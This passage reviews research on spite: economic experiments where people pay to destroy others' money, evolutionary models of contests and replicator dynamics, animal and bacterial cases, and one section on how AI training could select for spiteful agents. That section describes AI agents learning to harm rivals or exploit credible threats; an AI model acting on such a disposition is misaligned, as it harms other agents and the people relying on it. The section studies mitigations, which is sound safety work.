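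That leaves guilt and a stronger wish to harm or outdo others. The farmers' other decisions are evidence against a fixed negative weight on others' payoffs. In a public goods game with groups of three, each dollar a farmer contributed returned 50 cents to every member. Anyone with such a weight should have contributed nothing, because contributing cost them money and made the others richer. Only nine farmers (7.5 per cent) contributed nothing, so at least 29 of the 38 who destroyed money also contributed some. Average contributions were about the same in both areas (4.73 dollars on the poorer land and 4.45 on the richer).

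Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when there is something to gain together, but destroy each other's money when all that is at stake is who falls behind. This explanation is plausible, and it describes a competitive motive more than a love of harm. The evidence for an effect of scarcity itself is limited because the experiment compared only two areas, which may have differed in unrecorded ways. The gap among farmers who did not expect harm, which matters most for spite, is based on ten people in one area and three in the other. Jeon and Mago report a similar result from Saleh (2020), who found that Syrian refugees in camp districts with fewer facilities were more likely to destroy other people's money. The refugees also destroyed more when the victim came from another district of the camp rather than their own.

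### Deciding under the cover of a group

Guilt is easier to study because an experimenter can change how responsible people feel without changing the payoffs. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) did this with 795 Slovak university students, who could pay a small amount to reduce a stranger's earnings.

Some students decided alone. Others were in anonymous groups of three, where each member chose privately and the computer randomly picked one choice to count for the whole group. Nobody learned whose choice it was. In a third version, the three sat together and saw one another's choices. In a fourth, they had to talk and agree on a joint decision.

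| How students decided | Share who destroyed |
|---|---|
| Alone | 4% |
| In a group, privately | 13% |
| In a group, seen by the other members | 7% |
| In a group, by joint decision | 2% |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that some people want to do harm but normally hold back to protect their self-image. In a group, they can tell themselves that somebody else's choice probably counted. In the rule for Abbink and Herrmann's game, being in a group lowers the moral cost m and leaves the strength of spite s unchanged.

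Lower cost may also have contributed to the increase. A student's choice in a group counted only a third of the time, so choosing to destroy cost a third as much on average. Someone who enjoys choosing harm, whatever its result, might therefore do it more readily. But when the other members could see the choice, it was just as unlikely to count, and only 7 per cent destroyed. The lower cost can't explain the difference between 13 and 7 per cent, so being hidden from the others must have mattered too.

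Bauer and colleagues found the same pattern in an online experiment with a representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults, and again with 3,349 others. In the last experiment, the target could not harm anyone. People still destroyed more often in a hidden group than alone, so fear of attack can't explain the effect. This is some of the best evidence that a condition can increase destruction by loosening moral restraint, without making anyone more afraid or more spiteful.

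### When people can also be kind

Most joy-of-destruction games let people do harm or do nothing. Some people may choose harm only because they want to do something, so Bauer and colleagues added a kind option to their last experiment. Destruction was less common than in the earlier online experiment, which had recruited participants in a similar way. They warn that the usual game may exaggerate how many people want to destroy. But the target could also no longer act, so destruction may have fallen partly because participants had no reason to fear the target.

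Watson and colleagues let people help as well as harm. Their 346 online participants could pay up to 10 points to raise or lower another person's score by three times what they paid. About 66 per cent raised it, 25 per cent left it alone and only 8.4 per cent lowered it. Even 8.4 per cent may be too high an estimate of spite, because when the researchers later asked people what they had done, only 9 of the 16 who had lowered the score and answered the question correctly said that they had lowered it. The others may have misunderstood the game or been embarrassed.

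These results give further reason to doubt that the 30 per cent average measures spite. But Watson's experiment also differed from the usual game in other ways. Each unit of harm cost 0.33 instead of the more common 0.2, and the instructions called the other person a "partner", which may have encouraged generosity.

### Following other people's example

Watson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether spite spreads. Before deciding, most participants read that either the majority of earlier players or the highest scorer had raised, lowered or not changed their partner's score. The researchers had invented this information.

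People who read about spite were less generous than people who read about altruism, by 1.25 points on a scale from −10 (greatest harm) to +10 (greatest help), but they were still generous on average. It made no difference whether the example came from the majority or from the highest scorer. The experiment therefore shows that a bad example can make people less kind, but not that it can make them spiteful. Only 29 people in all seven conditions lowered the other person's score, so a change in spite would have been hard to detect.

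A real example set by people one knows may have far more influence. In *Social contagion of ethnic hostility*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2018) studied 327 pupils aged 13 to 15 at 13 schools in eastern Slovakia. The pupils belonged to the ethnic majority and lived near communities of Roma, a minority that has long faced hostility in the region. Each had €2 and could pay €0.20 to destroy €1 belonging to a pupil at a distant school. A list of typical names showed whether that pupil was Roma or from the majority.

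In groups of three classmates, the pupils decided one after another in random order and watched each other's choices. The table shows what the second pupil in each group did.

| What the first classmate did | Destroyed a majority pupil's money | Destroyed a Roma pupil's money |
|---|---|---|
| Left the money alone | 23% | 19% |
| Destroyed it | 51% | 77% |

Pupils treated Roma and majority targets about equally after a peaceful example, but were much more likely to harm a Roma pupil after a destructive one. The destructive example raised destruction by 58 percentage points for Roma targets and by 28 points for majority targets. The order was random, so the pupils who saw destruction had not been more hostile to begin with.

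Some participants may have done this because they expected the other pupil to destroy their money too, and they were more suspicious of Roma pupils. But if suspicion were the only cause, they should also have targeted Roma pupils after a peaceful example, and they didn't. Some may also have copied their classmates to avoid trouble after the experiment.

Bauer and colleagues tested whether a classmate's example changed what pupils considered acceptable. They described the game to another 204 adolescents and paid them for guessing how their schoolmates would rate a destructive choice. Most thought destruction was inappropriate whoever the victim was. When they heard that a classmate had already destroyed money, the share calling it appropriate rose by 11 percentage points if the victim was Roma and by 5 if not. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, though a second set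 of ratings gave clearer evidence of a difference.

The norm against harming Roma pupils seems more fragile, but the change in ratings is small compared with the change in behaviour, so changing norms probably explain only part of the result. The rest could be conformity, or hostility that pupils already felt but would show only after someone else had. The experiment can't separate these, though it seems very unlikely that watching one classmate created a lasting desire to harm within a few minutes.

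### Heat and other stress

Conditions that change people's mood could affect how much they want to hurt others. In *Destructive Behaviour, Judgement and Economic Decision-making under Thermal Stress*, Almås, Auffhammer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,000 people in Kenya and the United States to laboratories at different temperatures. Heat made the Kenyan participants significantly more willing to destroy others' assets. It did not change most of the other types of economic decision they studied.

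Almås and colleagues report this effect of heat only for their Kenyan sample, so Jeon and Mago go too far in presenting it as general. The result could also be due to chance, because the study tested many outcomes in two countries. If the effect is real, irritation is one possible explanation. Another is that people in a hot room expect others to be bad-tempered.

Jeon and Mago describe another study of stress, in which Lohmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed Chinese students before and after the outbreak of COVID-19. Students with more exposure to the virus became more willing to harm others, but their generosity, patience and willingness to take risks did not change along with it. As in Namibia, hardship was associated with more destruction but not with less kindness. But exposure wasn't random, so other differences between the students may explain the result.

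Attempts to put people in a kinder mood have had mixed results. In an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond (2017), 22 per cent of participants destroyed money without a hug before the game, and none did after one. The hug might have reduced the wish to hurt someone, or it might have reassured people that their partner would not hurt them. Zhang and colleagues (2020) did check expectations when they reminded people of religion. The reminders made people give more to others but did not change how often they destroyed money or expected their partner to. Jeon and Mago, who report both experiments, infer that what encourages generosity does not necessarily restrain spite.

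### Political opponents

The meta-analysis found only weak evidence that people want to hurt some targets more than others. In joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, people destroyed about 5 percentage points more of the maximum when the victim came from another group, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. They did not clearly destroy more often. However, the average combines very different kinds of groups.

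Americans seem to be more spiteful towards political opponents, according to Jeon and Mago's account of Mill and Morgan (2022). Clinton voters were especially spiteful towards Trump supporters. Trump voters were more spiteful overall but treated both sides alike.

The experiment by Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago shows the motive more clearly because its targets could not strike back. When participants learned the other person's politics, both Democrats and Republicans destroyed more if that person was a political opponent. This effect was stronger among Democrats, whatever the other person earned. Republicans responded to politics only when they did not know the other person's income. When they knew it, they responded to inequality, unlike Democrats.

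Fear of attack can't explain these differences, and neither can price, since destruction was always free. People may have wanted to see opponents lose, which would be a spiteful preference directed at one group. They may also have thought opponents deserved it, or felt less guilty about harming them. Jeon and Mago also report that Hall and Whitt (2024) found that Americans destroyed their opponents' earnings to gain relative status and to punish. This suggests that many partisans were competing with the other side or retaliating for its politics, and fewer were enjoying harm for its own sake.

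Belonging to different groups may not by itself make people destroy more. In a 2013 experiment by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, players assigned to arbitrary groups attacked members of the other group about as often as members of their own. But the experiment used a first-strike game, in which fear was such a strong reason to attack that a mild dislike of outsiders would have been hard to detect.

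## Gains from relative success and from threats

Someone who pays 1 to destroy 5 of a stranger's money becomes poorer but gains 4 relative to the stranger. If the richer of the two gets a mate or a promotion that the other wanted, the payment may have been worth it. Spiteful people can also benefit from being known as spiteful, because others may give way to them. Either advantage could help a spiteful preference to spread, though biologists dispute whether harm that brings such advantages is truly spite.

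### Stability in large and small populations

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) define an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, as one that no mutant strategy can beat once everyone in a population uses it. A mutant here is anyone who behaves differently from the rest, either because of their genes or because they are trying something new. Behaviour with a higher payoff can spread without anyone reasoning about what to do, because successful individuals leave more offspring or attract more imitators.

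The original mathematics assumes an infinitely large population. A mutant who harms one opponent then has no effect on the average payoff of everybody else, so the behaviour can spread only if it raises the mutant's own payoff. In a small population, harming one opponent noticeably lowers that average.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy to small populations. Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, describes the test for stability, which compares the payoff of a single mutant in a population of N with the average payoff of the others. The common strategy is stable if no mutant would earn more than that average. A mutant can therefore succeed by lowering the others' payoffs, even if its own falls somewhat.

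Suppose that everyone has 10 and one mutant pays c to destroy h of one other person's money. The mutant has 10 − c, and the others have 10 − h/(N − 1) on average, so the mutant comes out ahead if

c/h < 1/(N − 1)

If the mutant loses 0.2 units for each unit of harm it inflicts, it ends up ahead of the others' average in any population smaller than six. For example, a mutant with 9 is ahead in a population of three, where the others average 7.5, but behind in a population of eleven, where they average 9.5.

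The condition is the same as the price rule for a player with a fixed spiteful weight of s = 1/(N − 1). Selection in a small population can thus favour people who act as if they disliked others' gains. The smaller the population, the more of their own payoff they should be willing to give up to cause a given amount of harm.

### A contest for a prize of 100

Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100. Each decides how much to spend, neither gets the money back, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study competition for political favours. If the first player spends x and the second spends y, the first earns on average

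100x/(x + y) − x

An extra unit of spending raises the first player's expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)². A self-interested player keeps spending until this gain falls to 1. When both spend the same amount, the Nash equilibrium is for each to spend 25 and earn 50 − 25 = 25.

| First player spends | Second player spends | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
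| 26 | 25 | 24.98 | 24.02 |
| 50 | 25 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Spending 26 instead of 25 lowers the first player's payoff by only 0.02 but lowers the rival's by 0.98. The first player's loss is small because 25 is the best amount for a self-interested player, and small departures from it barely reduce the payoff. The Nash equilibrium is therefore unstable if only relative payoffs matter. A player who spends 50 loses 8.3 and reduces the rival's payoff by 16.7.

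The escalation stops when both spend 50. Against a rival who spends 50, a player who spends x finishes ahead by

−(x − 50)²/(x + 50)

This difference in payoffs is negative unless the player also spends 50. A player who went back to spending 25 would earn 8.3 instead of nothing, but the rival would earn 16.7. Under selection on relative payoffs, both players therefore keep spending 50 and earn nothing on average.

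Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (2004), worked out this result for any number of players. If the whole population takes part in one contest, total spending in the stable outcome is always 100, whereas in the Nash equilibrium it is 50 with two players and 90 with ten.

Players can even spend more between them than the prize is worth. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the chance of winning depends on spending raised to the power 1.5, which gives the bigger spender a larger advantage. With two players, each spends 75 in the stable outcome and loses 25 on average. Either could avoid the loss by spending nothing, but the other would then win the prize for 75 and finish 25 ahead.

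High spending in a contest doesn't prove that the players are spiteful. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, points out that self-interested players would spend just as much if the losers had to pay for the winner's prize. With two players, the difference between winning 100 and losing 100 is 200, and in the Nash equilibrium for a prize of 200, each player spends 50. Leininger argues that contests in nature are usually like this, because whatever one animal takes is lost to the rest. That seems too general, since an animal that loses a fight over food doesn't always lose something it would otherwise have had.

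### Why a larger population weakens the effect

Most people compete with only a few of those around them at a time. Leininger therefore considers a population of N in which each contest is between two players chosen at random. Each non-mutant has a 1 in N − 1 chance of being the mutant's opponent, so the mutant's harm to others counts for only 1/(N − 1) as much as before. Stable spending is then 25 × N/(N − 1).

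| Population | Implied strength of spite, s | Stable spending | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 31.3 | 18.8 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

Even in a population of 11, players spend only 10 per cent more than self-interested players would. Levine's "normal" type, who puts a weight of −0.22 on an average stranger's payoff, would be stable only in a population of five or six. If relative success were the only source of spiteful preferences, people would have had to evolve or learn them in very small groups of competitors.

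The second column gives the spiteful preference that would be stable. Leininger finds it with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people choose what is best given their preferences, but preferences spread according to how much money their holders earn. This leads to the same spending as selection on behaviour does. In an infinite population, the only stable preference of this kind is self-interest.

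In one of Leininger's examples, a player who cares only about being ahead meets a self-interested one, and each knows what the other wants. The competitive player spends 44.4 and earns 22.2 on average, while the self-interested player spends 22.2 and earns 11.1. The competitive player earns twice as much as the rival, but less than the 25 that two self-interested players would each get. Caring only about being ahead therefore succeeds in a population of two but fails in a large one, where most self-interested players never meet the competitive player and go on earning 25.

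### Selection by payoff differences

Population size matters less if individuals compete for survival in pairs. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, show that spite can then spread even in an infinite population. A replicator equation describes how the share of each type in a population changes over time. In the standard version, a type's share grows if its average payoff is above the population average. Morgan and Steiglitz instead suppose that two individuals meet and compare their payoffs from that meeting. The one with the lower payoff may then switch to the other's type, with a probability proportional to the difference.

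If xᵢ is the share of type i, and aᵢⱼ is what type i gets from meeting type j, then the share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × Σⱼ xⱼ(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)

The symbol Σⱼ means the sum of the terms over all types j. Only the difference aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ matters, so lowering an opponent's payoff by 1 helps a type spread as much as raising its own by 1.

Morgan and Steiglitz illustrate this with the hawk–dove game, in which two animals meet over food worth 1. Hawks fight for it and doves don't. A fight reduces the two hawks' combined payoff by 2.

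| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk gets** | −0.5 | 1 |
| **Dove gets** | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the standard equation, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, and each type earns 0.25 on average. If 80 per cent of the population were hawks, a hawk would average −0.2 and a dove 0.1, so doves would increase.

Under the payoff-difference equation, doves die out. Two animals of the same type always get equal payoffs, and a hawk that meets a dove always gets 1 more than the dove, so the proportion of hawks grows whatever its current size. Every remaining animal ends up with a payoff of −0.5. Once hawks are the majority, an animal that becomes a hawk lowers its own average payoff, but it lowers the payoffs of the doves it meets by more.

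Morgan and Steiglitz also allow for selection that depends partly on such pairwise comparisons and partly on average payoffs. The equation then has its standard form, but with aᵢⱼ − α × aⱼᵢ in place of aᵢⱼ. This α (unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's) plays the same role as s in the simple spite formula. Morgan and Steiglitz expect it to be small in nature, since an animal's survival seldom depends on a single opponent.

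Hilbe (2011), in *Local Replicator Dynamics*, connects α to the number of rivals. In Hilbe's model the population is infinite, but individuals meet in random groups of N, and one member of each group may copy another who did better. Hilbe shows that the standard equation still applies if the payoff aᵢⱼ is replaced by

aᵢⱼ − (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)/N

Apart from a constant factor, which changes only the speed, this is aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ/(N − 1). So α equals 1/(N − 1), the same weight as in Leininger's contests. In groups of two, α is 1, and the equation becomes Morgan and Steiglitz's. As the groups grow, α falls towards zero, because each victim makes up a smaller share of the competition.

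| Group size | α | Hawks in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 to 0.33 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 11 | 0.1 | 61% |
| 101 | 0.01 | 51% |

The relevant number is therefore how many others an individual has to beat. A villager in a country of a billion people may be competing with only three neighbours for a piece of land.

Cooperation based on reciprocity can also break down in small groups. Hilbe considers a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up 1 point to give the other 3, and after each round there is a two in three chance of another. Tit for tat helps at first and then copies the partner's last move, so it loses the first round to a defector, who never helps, and can never make up the loss. In groups of two it therefore always finishes behind, and defectors replace it. Hilbe's formula implies that tit for tat can resist defectors only in groups of at least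 four, where tit for tat players who meet each other earn enough to compensate.

These models assume that group size determines the amount of spite. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, instead lets populations with different values of α compete, and finds that selection favours no spite in one prisoner's dilemma and the maximum in another. But Karev measures success after subtracting α times the opponent's payoff, so spite raises measured success whenever opponents have negative payoffs. Adding 3 to every payoff in the second game would make zero spite win there too, although the players would face the same choices, so the result is weak evidence about which preferences would spread.

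### Spite as a commitment

A spiteful preference can also bring in more money, and not just more than a rival gets, if other people know about it and adjust. In an ultimatum game over 10, a responder with strength of spite s who accepts an offer of y gets a utility of y − s(10 − y). Rejecting gives zero. The responder therefore rejects any offer below

10s/(1 + s)

A self-interested responder will accept an offer of almost nothing, so a self-interested proposer offers that little. If the proposer knows that the responder has s = 0.25, the best offer is 2, because the responder would reject anything less and leave the proposer with nothing.

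| Responder's strength of spite, s | Lowest offer the responder accepts | Left for the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.09 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

The responder never has to reject an offer, so it loses no money by making the threat. A self-interested responder could also threaten to reject 1, but the proposer would have no reason to believe it, because accepting 1 is better than getting nothing. A spiteful preference makes the threat credible by making the responder want to carry it out. The responder doesn't enjoy the extra money, since an offer of exactly 2 gives it a utility of zero, the same as no deal. But if preferences spread according to the money they earn, only the payoff of 2 affects how well the spiteful preference spreads.

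All this depends on the proposer recognising the preference. Suppose that a share q of responders has s = 0.25, the rest are self-interested, and proposers know q but can't tell who is who. An offer of 2 is always accepted and leaves the proposer with 8. An offer of nothing is accepted only by self-interested responders and earns the proposer 10(1 − q) on average. If fewer than one in five responders is spiteful, proposers offer nothing, and the spiteful ones gain nothing by refusing. If more than one in five is spiteful, proposers offer everyone 2, and the self-interested benefit just as much. Responders with a hidden spiteful preference never earn more than self-interested ones, and they earn less whenever a proposer offers an amount between 0 and 2.

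People might reveal such a preference through visible anger or a reputation for bearing grudges. But these signals must be hard to fake, or self-interested people would copy them and proposers would stop believing them.

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, prove that a preference for punishing unfair offers can succeed even among anonymous players if they interact in small groups, and that players then almost always split the money equally. Relative success can also favour rejecting unfair offers in small groups. A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 gives up 2 and makes the proposer lose 8, so the price of harm is 0.25. By Schaffer's test, that price is worth paying in a group of fewer than five.

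### When threats fail

Commitment works because the other side gives way, so it fails when both sides are committed. In the hawk–dove game above, a player with s above 1/3 prefers to fight whatever the opponent does. A self-interested opponent who knows this gives way, because 0 is better than −0.5, and the spiteful player gets 1. If both players are this spiteful, they fight and get −0.5 each.

Spite can spread and leave everyone worse off even without selection on relative success. Suppose that when two self-interested players meet, each fights half the time, and they earn 0.25 on average. Suppose also that the population is large, that everyone can recognise each other's preferences, and that preferences spread according to payoffs. Spiteful players do better while they are rare, because they mostly meet people who give way. Their share grows until it reaches 60 per cent, when both types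 earn 0.1, less than everyone earned when nobody was spiteful. At that point, 36 per cent of all meetings are fights between two spiteful players.

Two spiteful people can still agree on a bargain if each knows how spiteful the other is, but spite narrows the range of offers both will accept. If both have s = 0.25, the responder rejects offers below 2, and the proposer would rather have no deal than give away more than 8. The range shrinks to offers between 3.33 and 6.67 if both have s = 0.5, and to an equal split if both have s = 1.

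When proposers do not know what a responder will accept, this lack of room can cause deals to fail. Suppose 22 per cent of responders reject anything below 2 and the rest accept anything. A self-interested proposer offers 2, because keeping 8 for certain is better than a 78 per cent chance of 10, which is worth 7.8 on average. For a proposer with s = 0.25, offering 2 is worth only 7.5, because a quarter of the responder's 2 is subtracted from the proposer's 8. Offering nothing is still worth 7.8, so this proposer offers nothing, and 22 per cent of the negotiations fail.

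Relative success can have a similar effect between countries. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's concept to small sets of players, such as countries in one region. They find that players with evolutionarily stable preferences choose violent conflict over a peaceful division in more cases than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

### Spite in the training of AI systems

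Developers train many AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, a process that resembles selection. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton ask whether this could produce spiteful preferences. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This definition covers vengefulness and hostility to particular groups as well as a wish to harm people who have done nothing wrong, but it excludes punishment used only to deter.

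Both mechanisms above could operate in AI training. If developers run several agents together and keep the one with the highest score, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores, so a wish to harm may directly help it succeed. If agents can recognise one another's preferences, spite could also spread because rivals give in to a spiteful agent's demands. Macé and colleagues add that a system might learn spite by imitating vengeful people or by generalising wrongly from situations where harming others was useful.

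Training could also leave excessive vengefulness uncorrected. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another during training, the punishment never happens, so nothing selects against its harshness.

To reduce the first kind of pressure, Macé and colleagues propose selecting agents on absolute performance instead of performance relative to others. In the contest for 100, an agent that raised its spending from 25 to 50 would then score 16.7 instead of 25, and its rival's drop to 8.3 would not help it. This doesn't help in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, so they also suggest replacing such games with tasks that teach the same skills. It also doesn't remove the advantage of commitment, since the spiteful players in the hawk–dove example reached 60 per cent on absolute payoffs alone. Macé and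 colleagues therefore propose removing games of that kind from training as well.

They worry that a less spiteful AI could be easier to exploit. If it shared human values, rivals might offer it worse deals, just as a proposer offers less to a responder who will accept anything. They expect this effect to be fairly small, because the rivals may not know what shaped the AI's preferences, or may already have committed to a bargaining position. They also think measures against spite would matter most when developers had failed to give the AI the goals they intended, and humans would then have less reason to mind if it got a worse deal.

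If rivals can't tell how spiteful an AI is, making it less spiteful won't invite exploitation, but spite would also have given it no advantage as a commitment. Hidden preferences therefore weaken one of the reasons to expect spite. They don't weaken the concern about relative performance, since an agent can win by harming others whether or not anyone knows what it wants. That makes selection on absolute performance the better supported of the proposals. Macé and colleagues themselves are not confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI whose other goals had gone wrong, and they report no experiments.

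Tests of language models have mostly examined punishment of unfair or uncooperative players, which isn't evidence of a wish to harm the innocent. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that in four model families, the versions that reason before answering cooperated less than the ordinary versions. They punished less in some ultimatum and punishment games and more in others, depending on the family. The results may also depend on the form of the test. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that offering multiple-choice answers changed models' decisions in about half of its games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences measured with standard tests did not consistently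 predict how models behaved in three social dilemmas.

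## How natural selection can favour costly harm

An individual can gain more than it loses by harming others if the harm raises its rank or makes its threats believable. W. D. Hamilton considered a harder case, in which the individual doing the harm leaves fewer surviving offspring over its lifetime. In 1970 he showed that natural selection can favour such behaviour if the victims are less closely related to the actor than average. He had thought this impossible until discussions with George Price changed his mind.

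### Hamilton's rule

Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for a social act spreads if

−C + R × B > 0

C is the number of surviving offspring the actor loses through the act, B is the number the recipient gains, and R is the relatedness between them. If the act harms the recipient, B is negative, so R × B can make up for the actor's loss only if R is negative too. An act through which the actor loses 1 offspring and the victim loses 10 spreads if −1 − 10R is above zero, which requires R to be below −0.1.

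In general, selection favours harm only if the actor loses less than −R units of fitness for each unit the victim loses. The same rule describes a player with a fixed spiteful weight s, with s in place of −R and payoffs in place of fitness, although an insect can behave this way without wanting anything.

Relatedness can be negative because it compares the recipient with an average member of the population. If a share p of the population carries a gene, and the shares among actors and recipients are a and v, then

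R = (v − p)/(a − p)

Suppose carriers of a gene can recognise non-carriers and attack only them. Then a is 1 and v is 0, so R = −p/(1 − p).

| Share of the population carrying the gene | Relatedness to victims | Harm needed to outweigh a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | More than 99 |
| 9.1% | −0.1 | More than 10 |
| 20% | −0.25 | More than 4 |
| 80% | −4 | More than 0.25 |

A gene that lowers its carrier's fitness by 1 unit and the victim's by 10 spreads only once about 9 per cent of the population has it. New genes start in a single individual, so most genes like this would disappear long before becoming that common.

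The problem goes away if the actor loses nothing by causing harm. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, give the red fire ant as an example. Workers that carry a particular gene variant kill queens that lack it. The workers are sterile, so they lose no offspring by killing, and the variant can benefit even while it is rare.

Most animals can't detect a single gene in this way, but some can tell relatives from non-relatives. Their relatedness to non-relatives is usually only slightly negative. Suppose siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, make up 1 per cent of a large population. Relatedness to the whole population averages zero, so relatedness to everyone else is about −0.005, and selection would favour spite only if it harmed the victim about 200 times as much as the actor. If siblings made up 20 per cent of the population, relatedness to the others would be −0.125, which is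 enough for selection to favour an act that reduces the actor's fitness by 1 and the victim's by 10. Spite towards non-relatives is therefore most likely where a few families compete mainly with each other.

### Wilson's third party

In 1975 E. O. Wilson proposed that harm could also spread by helping a relative of the actor who takes no part in the encounter. Foster and colleagues write this condition as

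actor's cost + (victim's loss × relatedness to victim) < third party's gain × relatedness to third party

Honeybee workers cannot usually mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat these eggs, and the colony raises more of the queen's sons instead. A worker that eats such an egg loses a nephew (relatedness 0.15) and gains a brother (relatedness 0.25). Eating the egg barely reduces the number of offspring the worker has, so the condition holds.

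The worker is positively related to the nephew it kills, which seems to contradict Hamilton. The contradiction mostly disappears if we compare the victim with those who benefit instead of with the whole population. Patel and colleagues assume that competition is zero-sum, so that whatever the actor and victim lose, others gain. If Q₁ is the actor's genetic similarity to the victims and Q₂ its similarity to those who benefit, relatedness to the victims is

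R = (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂)

If Q₁ is 0.4 and Q₂ is 0.5, relatedness is −0.2. Even a close relative can count as negatively related if the harm benefits an even closer relative. Hamilton's and Wilson's accounts therefore differ largely in whom they compare the victim with.

Both accounts include only the actor's and the victim's own offspring. Some later writers defined spite as an act that lowers the actor's inclusive fitness, which also includes effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. Foster and colleagues point out that natural selection never favours such an act, so spite in that sense could not evolve.

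Many supposed examples of animal spite are probably selfish. Larvae of one kind of mosquito kill all the other larvae nearby before turning into pupae, but do not eat them. Hamilton suggested that this stops the others from eating the killer while it is a helpless pupa. Such delayed benefits are easier to rule out in sterile insects, because they will never have offspring who could benefit.

### Soldier wasps

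The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* usually lays one male and one female egg inside a moth egg. As the caterpillar grows, each wasp egg divides into 1,000 to 2,000 genetically identical embryos. Most develop into adults, but some become soldier larvae, which attack competitors and never reproduce. Female soldiers also kill most of their brothers.

In *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps*, Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007) argue that this is spite. The New York Times (2007) explains that in their model, a female soldier is genetically identical to her sisters but shares only some of her genes with her brothers. A few males can fertilise thousands of females, and the rest use up food that the sisters could eat.

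The model implies that soldiers should be more aggressive towards less related brothers. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues found the opposite in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (2014). They put each of 244 soldiers in a dish with developing embryos of the opposite sex and watched for an hour. Females attacked more often than males, as expected, but soldiers of both sexes attacked closer relatives more often.

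The evidence conflicts, because an earlier experiment had found more aggression towards less related wasps. Dunn and colleagues could use only the larger, late-developing soldiers, which mainly attack other species. The smaller, earlier-developing soldiers mainly attack their own species and may be better at detecting relatedness. The less related pairs also involved females whose fathers came from a strain kept in a laboratory for over 20 years, so those females may have differed in other ways.

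The killing may even benefit the brothers who die. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* (Otsuki, Uka and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a caterpillar produces 2,000 adult wasps and that males mate only with females from the same caterpillar. If every male survives, 40 males are enough when each can fertilise 50 females, and about 96 are needed when each can fertilise only 20. Any more males would take the place of females that their identical brothers could have mated with. Broods in Japan contained about 40 to 120 males, which fits the model well, though the researchers assumed rather than measured how many females a male can fertilise.

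If this is right, brothers and sisters agree about how many males should die. The killing could still be spite, because a dead male has no offspring of his own, but it would not be a conflict between the sexes. But if males often mate after leaving the caterpillar, extra brothers are worth more to other males than to the soldiers, so the sexes disagree about how many males should die.

It is also unclear what a soldier loses by killing a brother. A wasp gives up reproduction when it becomes a soldier, so it has no offspring left to lose. The killing therefore meets the strict definition of spite only if becoming a soldier and killing brothers count as one trait. Soldiers also protect their siblings from other parasites, and if they evolved mainly to do that, the trait is better described as altruism.

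### Bacterial toxins

Some bacteria produce toxins called bacteriocins that kill competing strains, and in some species a cell must burst to release them. Bacteria that carry the gene for a toxin also carry a closely linked gene for immunity to it. *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach* classifies producing the toxin as spite because the cell and its victims both lose, while immune relatives get more resources.

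Such toxins should be most useful when a strain is neither very rare nor very common. A very rare strain has few relatives nearby to benefit from the resources freed by killing competitors, while a very common one has few competitors to kill. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports that when parasites produced these toxins, hosts infected with several strains were less likely to die than hosts infected with only one. This suggests that the strains were killing each other, but comparing single and mixed infections can't show whether toxin production peaks when a strain is moderately common.

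*Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance* reports such a peak in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose strains harmed each other most when they were moderately different genetically. The peak probably has a different cause from the predicted one, and the researchers think that ecological differences between the strains may explain it. The experiment did not test the prediction about relatedness, because it did not vary how common the toxin producers were.

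It is also unclear whether a cell loses much by bursting. *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare* reports that where two toxin-producing strains of *E. coli* meet, nearly all the cells in some areas burst. These cells were responding to DNA damage from the rival's toxin and would have died anyway, so they lost almost nothing by bursting. This would count as spite only under a definition that doesn't require the actor to lose anything.

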